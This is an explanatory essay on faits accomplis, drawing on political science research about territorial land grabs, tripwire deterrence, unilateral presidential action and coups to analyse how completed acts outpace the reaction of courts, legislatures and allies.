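# Faits accomplis and the reaction lag of courts, legislatures and allies

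## What a fait accompli is and what it means for a check to react

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one side takes without the other's consent, hoping the other will give way instead of escalating. The term is most common in the study of conflict between states, where the usual example is seizing a small piece of territory. Something similar happens inside a state when officers arrest a president, or a president closes the parliament, and everyone else must decide whether to accept it.

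Dan Altman, a political scientist who studies territorial conquest, explains a fait accompli with the example of an armed thief who wants a stranger's wallet. The thief can shoot the stranger and take the wallet, demand it at gunpoint, or grab it and walk off. Grabbing it is a fait accompli. Shooting is brute force, which means imposing an outcome by disarming or defeating the other side. Demanding it is coercion, which means getting a concession by threatening harm if the other side refuses.

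These methods differ in how much cooperation they require from the victim. Brute force requires none. Coercion works only if the victim hands over the wallet, so a victim who does nothing has refused, and the thief must then shoot or leave. After a grab, the victim accepts the loss by doing nothing and can refuse only by chasing an armed person down the street.

The thief is betting that a wallet isn't worth the chase, which works only if the gain is small. Someone who would let a wallet go would probably run after a thief who had taken a child. Such bets sometimes go wrong. Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes, treats the fait accompli as the predominant mode of conquest today and traces many wars since 1945 to miscalculated faits accomplis.

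Van Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, sorts faits accomplis by whether the gain comes all at once or gradually, and by whether it comes with a threat. Many are deliberately carried out without one. Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956 is Jackson's example of a single decisive act that was not coercive. The gradual kind is called salami tactics, a series of faits accomplis that are each too small to provoke a serious response.

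### How the burden shifts

Before the grab, anyone who wants the wallet has to start a fight, but afterwards the owner has to start one to get it back. Jackson quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who called the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". The owner is as much in the right as before, but now has to run the risks of making the next move.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the strategist Thomas Schelling explains the advantage with a doctrine from accident law, the "last clear chance". Shortly before a collision, there is often a period when only one party can still stop or swerve, and the law holds that party responsible for the crash. Schelling argues that in strategy, the party with the last clear chance is often at a disadvantage, because its opponent has already arranged matters to suit itself and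 can wait. Gandhi's followers could stop trains by lying down on the tracks, because only the driver could then prevent a death.

Schelling's argument holds only if both sides want to avoid a fight. A defender who would welcome one, or could win it with few losses, is at little disadvantage from having to move second.

A defender can also try to pass the last chance back to the attacker by giving up its own way out in advance. Schelling's example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that an attacker can no longer count on its retreat. He thought a responsible government would find this hard to do convincingly, because its adversaries will expect it to reconsider when the moment comes and find some reason for leniency. Anyone planning to seize power at home can expect the same of judges and legislators, whose job is to deliberate.

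### Seizures of power inside a state

The coup is the most familiar seizure of power. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as any illegal and open bid by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. This excludes a general who advises a prime minister to resign, because that pressure is legal, and a crowd or rebel army, because it comes from outside the state. It also excludes rumored plots, which are not open bids and which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. An attempt need not involve any deaths, and most are bloodless. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary.

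Their definition leaves out leaders who act against their own constitution. Political scientists call this a self-coup, or autogolpe, in which a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, identifies self-coups by their suddenness, their illegality and the leader's direct involvement. Their purpose is to weaken the institutions that could block the leader. In the plainest version, an elected president suspends the constitution and rules without it.

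A slower route is what Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls executive aggrandizement. An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time through legal channels, such as a referendum, a new constitutional assembly, or a statute passed by a friendly majority. Because people voted for each change or an elected official lawfully decreed it, the leader can present it as the will of the people. Brookings' *Democratic erosion* also includes interference with civil service independence. Goldsmith notes that self-coups overlap with such incremental takeovers, which he describes as "quasi-legal".

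A coup does not fit neatly into these categories. Officers who arrest a president are using brute force against the president. For everyone else, including the garrison commanders who were not in the plot, the judges, the legislators and the neighboring governments, the arrest is a fait accompli. The plotters have not defeated these people and are counting on them not to act. But a coup captures the whole executive, which is hardly a limited gain, and the country as a whole may have every reason to fight for it. The plotters can still succeed because people decide individually whether to resist, and each commander or judge who does so runs a personal risk for a benefit that everyone shares.

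Another difference is that there is usually no authority between states that can order a seized island returned to its owner, whereas inside a state there normally is an authority that can reverse an unlawful act. Legally, the burden never shifts inside a state, because an unlawful decree remains unlawful however long it stands. In practice, somebody still has to bring the case, win it, and get officials and security forces to obey the ruling. Executive aggrandizement weakens even the legal position, because the leader may have changed the law first.

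### Who can respond, and with what

A check here means any person or body that can stop, reverse or punish an unlawful use of power. Courts can declare an act void, order officials to stop, and later convict those responsible. They can also grant interim relief, a temporary order that sets what may be done until they decide the case. But courts generally wait for someone to sue, and they depend on others to carry out their orders.

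Legislatures have broader powers. They can withhold money, pass a law against the act, open an investigation and, in many systems, dismiss the executive. To do any of this, members must be able to meet and muster a majority, so closing the building is a common early move in a self-coup. Bermeo observes that legislatures and courts can become the means of aggrandizement where the leader's supporters already control them.

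Officials are the check that needs the least procedure. A soldier who refuses to fire, or a treasury clerk who refuses to release funds, can stop an act as it happens, without a motion or hearing. According to Powell and Thyne, civilians inside the government frequently launch a coup attempt alone, and the military then decides whether it succeeds. Each official has to guess what the others will do, which weakens this check.

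Foreign governments are the most remote check. They can refuse to recognize the new rulers, cut aid, impose sanctions or suspend the country from an international organization, and in rare cases they send troops. Most of these measures make it harder for the new rulers to hold on to power but don't remove them.

### The stages of reaction lag

Reaction lag is the time from the first visible sign of an act to a response that takes effect. It can be split into five stages: noticing, naming, agreeing, deciding and enforcing. The split is useful because different acts exploit different stages.

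Coups are quick to notice because they are open by definition, but aggrandizement can take years to notice because its signs are spread over many separate, mostly dull laws and appointments.

Naming an act means deciding what kind of act it is. The powers of a check often depend on the category. For example, a foreign ministry whose rules require it to suspend aid after a coup has to decide whether there has been one. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) show how unsettled the word's meaning is in *Forum*, a set of essays that followed the attack on the US Capitol of January 6, 2021. In the seventeenth century, "coup" meant a bold act by a ruler outside the common law. Scholars today mostly use the word for acts against a ruler, so a self-coup falls outside many of their definitions.

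Contributors Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba doubt that scholars can impose a precise meaning on "coup", since the public uses the word to express outrage at very different violations. They would ask instead whether an act removes a leader or keeps one in power, and whether the means are at least ostensibly constitutional. Another contributor, Mwita Chacha, finds that the African Union has applied the label selectively, paying little attention to leaders who stay in power unconstitutionally, although its rules cover them too. Bermeo similarly argues that democracy is particularly hard to defend against slow backsliding, because the situation is fluid and ill-defined.

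Agreeing is the stage at which enough people come to the same view to act on it. For a single judge, this takes no time. A legislature needs a majority, an alliance may need unanimity, and army officers need to be confident that their colleagues will back them. People can privately share a view for weeks without acting on it if none of them knows that the others share it.

The formal decision comes next, with its notice periods, hearings, quorums and signatures. Enforcement is the last stage, and the lag continues until it happens, so a judgment that the police ignore does not end the lag. A case can also move back to an earlier stage. If a higher court issues a stay, which suspends a lower court's ruling during an appeal, a case that had reached enforcement may return to waiting for a decision.

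A demolition in west London shows the stages on a small scale. The Firestone tyre factory, an Art Deco building on the Great West Road, closed in February 1980, and a development company bought it that August. According to *The Firestone Factory* (1981), an article in a local history journal, a government inspector visited in the same week and decided to "spot-list" it, an emergency procedure that would have protected it from demolition. The department could not find a senior civil servant to sign the papers before the bank holiday weekend. On the Saturday the company sent in demolition workers, who targeted the main features of the facade, including the ceramic tiles around the entrance.

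C20 Society's *Firestone Factory, Brentford* dates the bulldozing to the Sunday and reports that the developers knew what was coming because the department had telephoned them on the Tuesday. In *Pre-Emptive Demolition and Interim Protection*, the conservationist Marcus Binney, who watched the last swings of the wrecker's ball, calls the demolition the classic case of its kind.

The department's inspector had judged that the building deserved protection, but nobody had yet signed the order. The lag was only a matter of days, which is quick for a government office, but the owner needed only a weekend to demolish the building. If the account of the telephone call is right, the department's own warning prompted the demolition. The owner was also in a better legal position than someone who seizes power, because no order yet forbade the demolition.

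A signature could do little for the tiles once they were in pieces. Hardening is the process by which a completed act becomes harder to undo over time, and it happens almost instantly when a facade is smashed. Political acts usually harden more slowly, as dismissed officials find other jobs, agencies lose the people who knew how to run them, and businesses sign contracts under the new rules. Political Wire's *Trump’s ‘Lightning Speed’ Outpaces the Courts* (2026) relays a New York Times report on this danger in lawsuits over mass firings, spending and the restructuring of US agencies, where a final ruling against the president may come too late to undo much in practice.

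A check's reversal window is the period after an act is complete during which the check would still consider it worth undoing. Checks facing the same act can have windows of different lengths, because a legislature whose existence is at stake will accept losses that a distant ally will not. The reaction lag can start before the act is complete if the preparations are visible. A check that interprets them correctly may be through most of its lag by the time the window opens.

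## How states take territory by fait accompli

Land disputes offer the best evidence on whether a fait accompli lasts, because a seizure has a date and a place, and it is usually clear who held the land afterwards. Altman compiled the main list of such seizures for *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, a 2017 article on how states have gained territory from one another since 1918.

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, sorts territorial gains by the method used to make them. A land grab is an attempt to take a small part of another state without its permission, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014. An attempt to conquer a whole state, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, counts as brute force instead. Germany's gain of the Sudetenland in 1938 was a coerced cession, because Czechoslovakia gave up the territory under German threats.

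An early version of the article, covering 1918 to 2015, reports 105 land grabs and only 12 coerced cessions. PoliSciData's *States Win Territory by Fait Accompli, Not Coercive Threats*, a summary of the published version, gives 112 and 13 for a period one year longer. The comparison somewhat favors land grabs, because the 105 include grabs that the taker later lost, whereas a threat counts only if the other side handed over territory. But in 52 of the 105 cases the taker still held the land when the dispute ended, more than four times the number of cessions. The counts leave out threats that gained nothing, so they can't show how often threats fail.

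Of the 105 land grabs, 77 were initial grabs, and 28 of those met an immediate grab in return. More than a third of the initial grabs (28 of 77) became wars, a poor record for a method meant to gain territory without war.

Ten years after the dispute, states that had seized land still held it in 50 cases, excluding seizures after 2005. So a state that still held the land when the dispute ended hardly ever lost it in the following decade, and the seizures that fail mostly fail early. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, concludes from Altman's research that a vigorous military response while the seizure is under way is often enough to defeat it.

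Altman's totals aren't enough to tell whether a victim who waits loses the chance to respond. The same pattern would appear if delay made no difference, because victims who care enough to fight tend to do so at once, and those who have done nothing after a year may never have meant to. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally determined victims who responded at different speeds for unrelated reasons, and the totals don't include that comparison.

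When a victim retakes the land, the list counts the first grab as a failure and the retaking as a success, which pulls the overall success rate toward half. The 52 cases therefore don't mean that a first grab has an even chance of lasting.

States also choose their targets selectively. Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that they have increasingly targeted places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the risk of war is lower. Places that seemed likely to provoke a fight are mostly missing from the data because nobody tried to take them, so a planner would be badly wrong to apply the average success rate to a populated, defended province.

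Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, extends the evidence to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center. That total covers conquest attempts in general, so it isn't directly comparable with the 105. Large conquests have become less common since 1945, while small seizures have continued. Writing in War on the Rocks during the standoff between China and India in Ladakh, Altman reported four attempts to conquer entire countries since 1945 and 66 seizures of smaller areas.

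### Why states grab instead of threatening

States rarely give up territory under threat, partly because a threat works only if the owner cooperates, and a government that hands over territory has to defend that decision at home. Altman also points out that a state doesn't need credibility to seize territory, although a reputation for being willing to fight helps it keep what it takes. A seizure can also surprise the owner, whereas after a public demand the owner knows where to send troops.

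If states mostly gain land by grabbing it, a crisis can be seen as a challenger looking for gains it can make unilaterally while its adversary tries to close off those opportunities. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises this way. Scholars had usually described them as contests in which each side tries to show that it is more willing to fight.

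Seizing territory still needs an explanation, because it can end in a war that neither side wants. If an owner would rather lose an island than fight for it, and both governments know this, they could agree on a transfer and avoid the risk of war. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar addressed this puzzle in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) with a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of what each side does when it anticipates the other's choices. The model, which Tarar did not test against historical cases, has an informational mechanism and a commitment mechanism, both familiar from bargaining theory.

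Owners know best how hard they would fight for their land and have reason to exaggerate, so a challenger learns little from talks. It may instead seize a piece of land that most owners would give up without a fight, accepting some risk that this one will fight. On this view, land grabs lead to war when the challenger misjudges the owner's willingness to fight.

A commitment problem can arise even if nobody is bluffing. An owner who promises to hand over an island next year could spend the year fortifying it and then refuse. A challenger who expects this has a reason to seize the island now, before it is fortified. Jackson, writing in War on the Rocks, presents Tarar's argument as one about commitment.

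A calculation much cruder than Tarar's shows how size and delay interact. Suppose the land is worth V to its owner, who could retake it with probability p at a cost of C. Fighting makes sense only if pV is greater than C, so the taker can keep anything worth less than C/p to the owner. If the chance of success is 0.5 and the cost is 10, the limit is 20. If the taker then digs in, cutting the owner's chance to 0.3 and raising the cost to 15, the limit rises to 50. An owner who values the land at 30 throughout would fight in the first week but not in the tenth. This is the simplest form of hardening, and the reversal window closes when the limit rises above the land's value to its owner.

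In a later model, from Hastey's *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2020), one side is growing stronger, and any shift in power can be enough to prompt a seizure if the state making it would lose little by it. An older theory holds that rising states challenge declining ones only when the two are nearly equal in power. Hastey compares China's seizures in the South China Sea with its restraint in the East China Sea, where its rival is Japan.

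All these models assume that the taker wants the land. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, doubt that this explains most seizures since 1945, because the areas are often so small and have so little material or ethnic value. They argue that states more often take territory to be seen taking it, and that officers' career incentives are often a cause. If they are right, a defender who judges the risk to an island by its value may badly underestimate the chance that it will be seized.

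### Crimea and the Falklands

Russia took Crimea in February and March 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled the country and an interim government took over. Soldiers without insignia occupied key sites and surrounded Ukrainian bases. By Colas's account, Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, calls the seizure a classic fait accompli but an outlier in size.

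Ukraine did not attack to recover Crimea, and its Western partners responded with sanctions instead of troops. More than a decade later, after meeting Vladimir Putin in August 2025, Donald Trump agreed to back a plan under which Ukraine would cede Crimea and the Donbas, according to a Guardian report cited in Al Majalla's *Are land grabs becoming the norm in today's world?* Trump later partly backed away from the plan.

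Argentina made a similar bet in April 1982, when it seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it had long claimed. Precedent favored Argentina, because the Falklands is the only one of the 36 island seizures Altman counts since 1918, involving 28 different cases, that led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them.

Britain sent a fleet and retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina in about ten weeks. *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* (roughly, "Compellence and coercive diplomacy as responses to faits accomplis"), a study by Onishi (大西, 2023) from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes Argentina's reasoning in detail. The military government thought Britain had more important concerns than a few distant islands and noted that Britain was cutting its navy. It also expected the United States to stay neutral. It was so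 confident that it had prepared no defense against a British attempt to retake the islands. American officials warned repeatedly that Britain would fight and win, but the government did not change its mind.

Argentina's junta originally planned to expel the British garrison and withdraw, leaving the islands under an international administration while the two countries negotiated. But crowds in Argentina celebrated the landing, and the head of the unpopular government responded by declaring that Argentina would never leave. After that, withdrawing would probably have brought the government down, even though no one had yet fortified the islands.

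Russia and Argentina made much the same guess about their opponents, but only Russia guessed correctly. The most obvious difference is the opponent each faced. Kofman describes Crimea as a great power's move against a weak state without allies, while Argentina had taken territory from Britain, which had a stronger military. Speed alone explains less of the difference. Britain needed weeks to get its forces to the South Atlantic, but Argentina had done little with the time, so the British arrived while the seizure could still be reversed.

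### Demanding the land back

A government that has lost territory may hope to recover it by threats alone. Specialists call this compellence, which means using a threat to make someone do something rather than refrain from it. Onishi studied how well compellence works after a fait accompli, using a dataset of military threats between states that includes 104 from 1946 to 2001. Onishi kept the cases in which one side had already changed the situation, apparently meant to keep it that way, and faced a demand to reverse the change. The study excluded coups because they are domestic.

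The threat succeeded in one of the ten remaining cases, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, compared with about a third of threats across the whole postwar dataset. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but in exchange the United States lifted its blockade, promised not to invade the island and agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

All nine failures led to fighting. In six, force restored the earlier position, though sometimes slowly. Saudi Arabia occupied the Buraimi oasis, on the borders of Oman and Abu Dhabi, in 1952, and Britain did not retake it until 1955. In the other three, the change stood. Egypt kept the Suez Canal, which it had nationalized in 1956, and Israel held Sinai through the fighting with Egypt that began in 1969. Pakistan withdrew from a disputed post in the Rann of Kutch after a ceasefire with India in 1965, but an arbitration tribunal then awarded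 Pakistan the land.

Suez is unusual because Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, appears to have planned around his opponents' reaction lag. He thought Britain was most likely to attack immediately after the nationalization, when it had no force in the Mediterranean ready to do so. He expected world opinion to move toward Egypt as the weeks passed, making intervention less likely. Britain and France did attack, to Nasser's astonishment. They then had to stop, largely because of American and Soviet pressure, and Egypt kept the canal.

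Onishi traces the failures to what the takers believed. In five cases they thought the other side would not use force, and in seven they thought they could hold out if it did. Some held both beliefs. In Suez and the Falklands, public enthusiasm had also made retreat politically dangerous. Either belief can make a threat fail in any setting, but Onishi argues that both are especially common after a fait accompli, because a government that expects a strong military response usually doesn't attempt the seizure. Those that go ahead are disproportionately optimistic, and they tend to remain so until the fighting proves them wrong.

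Onishi's ten cases are a small sample, and some differ greatly from the textbook fait accompli. They include seizures made with large-scale force, such as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, which Altman classes as brute force. The findings are still a reason not to rely on a stern demand once the act is complete. Richard Maass argues in *Salami Tactics* (2021) that the victim bears the burden of making the next move when only direct military confrontation can undo a physical change.

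A state that loses territory to a fait accompli can take something in return instead of accepting the loss or launching a full attack. Altman gives the example of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. If China seized only the largest island, Japan could occupy the smaller ones while they were still empty. China would then have to decide whether to attack. Japan would have to act quickly, since China could land on the other islands too.

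### The argument over tripwires

Seized territory is hard to take back, which makes deterrence attractive. A tripwire is a small force that cannot stop an attack but is expected to trigger a larger response if attacked. The defender tries to settle the decision to fight in advance by ensuring that its own soldiers will be among the first casualties. Schelling's main example was the Allied garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War, about 12,000 troops deep inside Soviet-controlled territory. He thought their deaths would leave Western governments with no graceful way to stay out.

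Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis. He thinks declaring that one will defend a place is less reliable, and that a state able to deter an invasion may not be able to deter a small grab. He considers the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkakus a serious vulnerability. He also worries about islands in the Spratlys, a disputed group in the South China Sea, where severe weather can force garrisons to evacuate and China could land before they return. Colas reports that most land grabs since 1990 have been in places without a garrison. This doesn't prove that garrisons deter, because states usually station troops in places they already value and would fight for.

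Altman himself has reservations about sending troops to disputed land, which can provoke the other side and may itself be a fait accompli. An ally's soldiers may not be enough to deter the other side, and for the United States the risks of sending its own may outweigh the benefits.

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast reject the tripwire approach altogether in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). Their first objection is that soldiers' deaths don't reliably bring their country into a war. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a larger intervention, and the United States eventually withdrew from both. In the autumn of 1941, German submarine attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, and President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Survey evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Michael Tomz, people judged a president more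 harshly for backing down from a threat if 20 Americans had died. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the effects of forward-deployed troops more directly and found them small, confined to certain situations or absent.

Reiter and Poast also argue that an attacker who fully expects a response may still strike, hoping to finish before reinforcements arrive and then hold a stronger position. They cite Korea as evidence. In March 1949, the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, was told as many as 20,000, and declined. By that September, the North Koreans estimated that there were between 500 and 2,400. Stalin gave his approval in April 1950 on condition that the war be quick, telling Kim that "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses."

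Stalin counted on reaction lag but misjudged it. American forces arrived in time to keep a foothold in the South, and the war ended three years later near the original border. The tripwire therefore failed to deter the invasion, although the United States did intervene, as the tripwire was supposed to guarantee. It is less certain why deterrence failed. The communists had also won in China between Stalin's two decisions, and Reiter and Poast do not go as far as saying that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion.

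The argument against tripwires is stronger for Berlin. Soviet and East German archives contain no sign that leaders discussed invading West Berlin, even as a contingency, so it is hard to credit the garrison there with preventing an attack. A defender of tripwires could reply that nobody discussed an invasion because the garrison made the idea hopeless. Still, the evidence for Berlin as the standard example of a successful tripwire is much weaker than it looked in 1966.

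Reiter and Poast recommend deploying forces large enough to change the local balance, or at least to slow the attacker. They argue that a substantial British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred the German attack, which depended on crossing the country quickly. Britain had no troops there, so the case supports their view of large deployments but doesn't show whether a small one would have worked.

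### Small grabs and large invasions

Much of this disagreement comes from using one term for two kinds of attack. Reiter and Poast define a fait accompli as a rapid conquest that defeats the tripwire force before help can arrive. Germany's march through Belgium and North Korea's attempt to conquer South Korea fit that definition, but under Altman's they are closer to brute force. A few hundred soldiers might discourage a government from landing on an empty island but not from sending an army to take the capital.

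Kofman had made a similar complaint about American defense planners the year before. Planners worry about Russia overrunning the Baltic states or China invading Taiwan, and they call these scenarios faits accomplis. Kofman objected that both would be conquests of whole countries, which would certainly fight back. He described the essence of a fait accompli as "winning without fighting because you expect the other side not to show up". A more plausible Russian fait accompli would be the seizure of a border town in Estonia or the demilitarized Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, though Kofman thought even these unlikely.

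The right defence depends on whether the danger is a rapid invasion or a small land grab. Against a rapid invasion, the military balance matters a great deal. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours, which would leave NATO little time to make decisions. For small grabs, Kofman thinks the balance matters much less than whether the taker expects a fight. He cites Sweden's decision to station a small force on the island of Gotland as a cheap and sensible precaution, because anyone who landed there would have to confront soldiers.

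A small garrison does not always deter a seizure. Argentina overpowered Britain's garrison on the Falklands without killing any of its members. The soldiers' presence had not persuaded the junta that Britain would fight, but Britain did, even though it had no deaths to avenge. Planners would also be mistaken to prepare only for small seizures, since Russia, having seized Crimea, launched an invasion aimed at Kyiv in February 2022.

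## When a completed act defeats a domestic check

A president who acts without Congress or the courts may gain the same advantage as a state that grabs land, by leaving the other side to make the next move. Most research on this concerns directives issued by American presidents, which are usually lawful or at least arguably so. A seizure of power is much more extreme, so some of the findings apply to it better than others.

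### Presidents who move first

Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, treat the US Constitution as an incomplete contract that sets up the branches of government but leaves many of their powers undefined. It doesn't settle, for example, whether a president may send troops abroad without a declaration of war. Presidents can therefore claim a disputed power by using it quickly and without notice, which presents the other branches with what Moe and Howell call a fait accompli. If Congress and the courts can't or won't respond effectively, the president wins by default. A response could take years, by which time the president may have got much of what he wanted.

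Congress is badly placed to respond because a repeal has to pass through committees and both chambers, and failure at any step blocks it. If a repeal passes, the president can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override. Congress has overridden about 7 percent of vetoes, according to Moe and Howell. In 2019, Congress voted to end a national emergency that President Trump had declared to spend defense money on a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the override failed (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, 2026).

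Members of Congress also have little reason to defend Congress as an institution. Each answers to a district or state, so a member from a conservative district will oppose an order on civil rights and a member from a liberal one will support it, regardless of how the order affects the balance of power. They might all gain by defending Congress together, but each does better by leaving that work to others. Garrison commanders face much the same problem during a coup, with much more at stake.

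Moe and Howell illustrate the president's advantage by placing policies along a line. To use invented numbers, suppose current policy is at 30, the median member of Congress wants 50 and the president wants 90. To override a veto, Congress needs the vote of a member who wants 65. If only Congress can propose changes, it passes 50, and the president signs because 50 is closer to 90 than 30 is. A president who can act alone moves policy to 65 instead. Congress would prefer 50, but the president would veto that change, and the member who wants 65 wouldn't help override the veto.

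A president who went all the way to 90 would do worse. The member at 65 prefers 50 to 90 and would vote for the override, leaving the president with 50 when 65 was available. The gain has to be small enough that Congress won't reverse it. Moe and Howell think this model understates presidential power, because it assumes Congress can act whenever enough members want it to.

The advantage largely disappears when the president needs new money, because Congress can then defeat the plan by doing nothing, and the president has to assemble the majority. Moe and Howell call this Congress's trump card, though they note that presidents can often draw on existing funds or slip a request into a large spending bill. Anyone seizing power therefore has a reason to control the treasury early.

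In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court rejected Trump's claim to unlimited tariff powers under an emergency statute. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in that case of a "retrieval problem". If the Court reads a doubtful statute as giving the president a power, Congress may find it almost impossible to take that power back over a veto. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that Congress can also apply pressure through budgets, confirmations and oversight.

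Dreeben and colleagues agree with Kavanaugh on this point and list powers that Congress has recovered. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 passed the House by 388 votes to 5 and ended four standing emergencies. But Congress began cataloging emergency powers only after President Nixon had stretched one of them in 1970, and in 2025 it was still repealing a 1991 authorization for war against Iraq. These cases show that Congress can recover powers, but slowly, as Moe and Howell expected.

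### When Congress could have acted first

Unlike a land grab, many unilateral policies surprise nobody. David Foster, in *Why doesn't Congress preempt the president's unilateral policies?*, points out that Congress often has the first opportunity to act, and that the president issues a directive only after a bill has failed. After Congress failed to pass a broader immigration law, President Obama created a program to defer the deportation of immigrants who had arrived as children. In 1942, Congress gave President Franklin Roosevelt the power to control farm prices because members knew he would otherwise try to control them on his own.

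Foster's argument also undermines the usual explanation of gridlock. Members who like current policy can normally keep it by blocking a bill. If they know the president will change the policy anyway, blocking the bill no longer saves it, so they should be at least as willing to pass a bill as to block it. Members who dislike risk should prefer to pass one, since a law is likely to be a stable compromise, while directives may swing from one president to the next. Foster's working paper, *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020), considers a further advantage of legislating, that members who write a bill can choose its contents.

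Foster argues that members of Congress still fail to legislate because voting for a compromise marks them as moderates, whom primary voters and interest groups may punish. A member can therefore prefer the bill and still vote against it. In that case Congress had plenty of time, and a faster procedure would not have helped.

This weakens the comparison between land grabs and ordinary policy. It weakens the comparison with a seizure of power less, because plotters usually try to hide their intentions, whereas Foster's members know what the president intends. The 1942 case is an awkward example of Congress acting before a president could, because Congress did so by granting the power he was about to claim.

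### Do presidents hold back?

If presidents expect Congress, the courts or voters to punish them, they may never attempt the acts that would provoke the strongest reaction. Moe and Howell expect this restraint, so evidence of it doesn't refute their theory. But the fear of punishment still limits how much power an ambitious president can take by moving first.

In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, Reeves and Rogowski tested whether voters punish presidents for acting alone. They had about 1,700 American adults read short descriptions of invented presidential candidates with goals on marijuana, corporate taxes or troop deployments. In some descriptions the candidate would work through Congress, and in others the candidate would act alone. Respondents rated the candidates who would act alone lower, and the penalty was largest among people who agreed with the goal. On taxes, acting alone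 reduced the estimated chance of approval by 51 percentage points more among people who strongly shared the candidate's view than among those who strongly opposed it. On marijuana, the difference was 14 points.

A second survey, of 1,000 adults, asked about nine real actions by presidents from Lincoln to Obama. People who disapproved of executive orders in general were less likely to support each of the nine, even the order freeing slaves during the Civil War. The paper presents this result cautiously, because nobody can observe how people would have judged the same policies had Congress passed them.

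These surveys measure the public's reaction. Reeves and Rogowski only infer that this reaction may constrain presidents, and they did not observe a president giving up a plan. They used invented candidates because real cases are misleading. If presidents avoid acting alone where the backlash would be worst, the actions they do take will make the backlash seem smaller than it is. They suggest this may explain why Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*, found so little effect. Reeves and Rogowski's later study, *Unilateral Inaction* (2022), found that respondents penalized presidents for acting alone even when the alternative was no change.

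Bolton and Thrower (2015) found in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* that when Congress has the capacity to constrain the executive, presidents issue fewer executive orders while the opposing party controls it, but they issue more when Congress is weak.

Some of that restraint may be concealment, however. Kaufman and Rogowski, in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, examined directives from 1946 to 2020 and found that presidents facing an opposed Congress switch from executive orders to memoranda and other less visible instruments. In a count of executive orders alone, the switch would look like restraint. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone*, Rogowski stressed that presidents often use these other tools, while Dino Christenson argued that major unilateral actions are scarce because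 presidents fear the public reaction. Both could be right, since Rogowski is counting all directives and Christenson only the significant ones.

Public disapproval probably restrains someone seizing power less than it restrains a president who wants to win the next election, because a plotter who plans to cancel the election may not have to care about approval ratings. Concealment matters at least as much to a plotter as to an ordinary president, because it shortens the time others have to see the act coming.

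### Taking a whole government

A coup is brute force toward the president it removes but a fait accompli toward third parties. Altman draws the same distinction for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which was brute force only toward Kuwait. A coup can therefore be a fait accompli, even though Altman's view that faits accomplis don't suit unlimited aims seems to rule coups out.

Research on coups supports this reading. The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes them as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Plotters succeed by persuading other officers that success is inevitable. They may bluff that most of the army has already joined them, a claim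 that becomes true if enough officers believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

Capozza's *When Coups Win* presents a theoretical model of coups in which people's beliefs count more if they have weapons, hold command or are close to the events. In the model, adding unarmed people to the plot contributes nothing. On that view, officers near the capital settle the outcome first, and judges and legislators must then deal with what those officers have accepted.

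Iraq's seizure of Kuwait is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects third parties to accept a completed act, because a coalition drove Iraq out about seven months later. The coalition could use armies that the invasion had left intact, whereas judges and legislators have no armies of their own and are within the plotters' reach.

### What a legal order changes

A court that declares a decree void also tells every official at once which side is acting lawfully. If people's choices in a crisis depend on what they expect others to do, a prompt ruling could help the defenders in the same way that a false report of victory helps the plotters. This is an inference from Singh's account, and he did not test it. A ruling would have this effect only if officials heard it and expected their colleagues to follow it.

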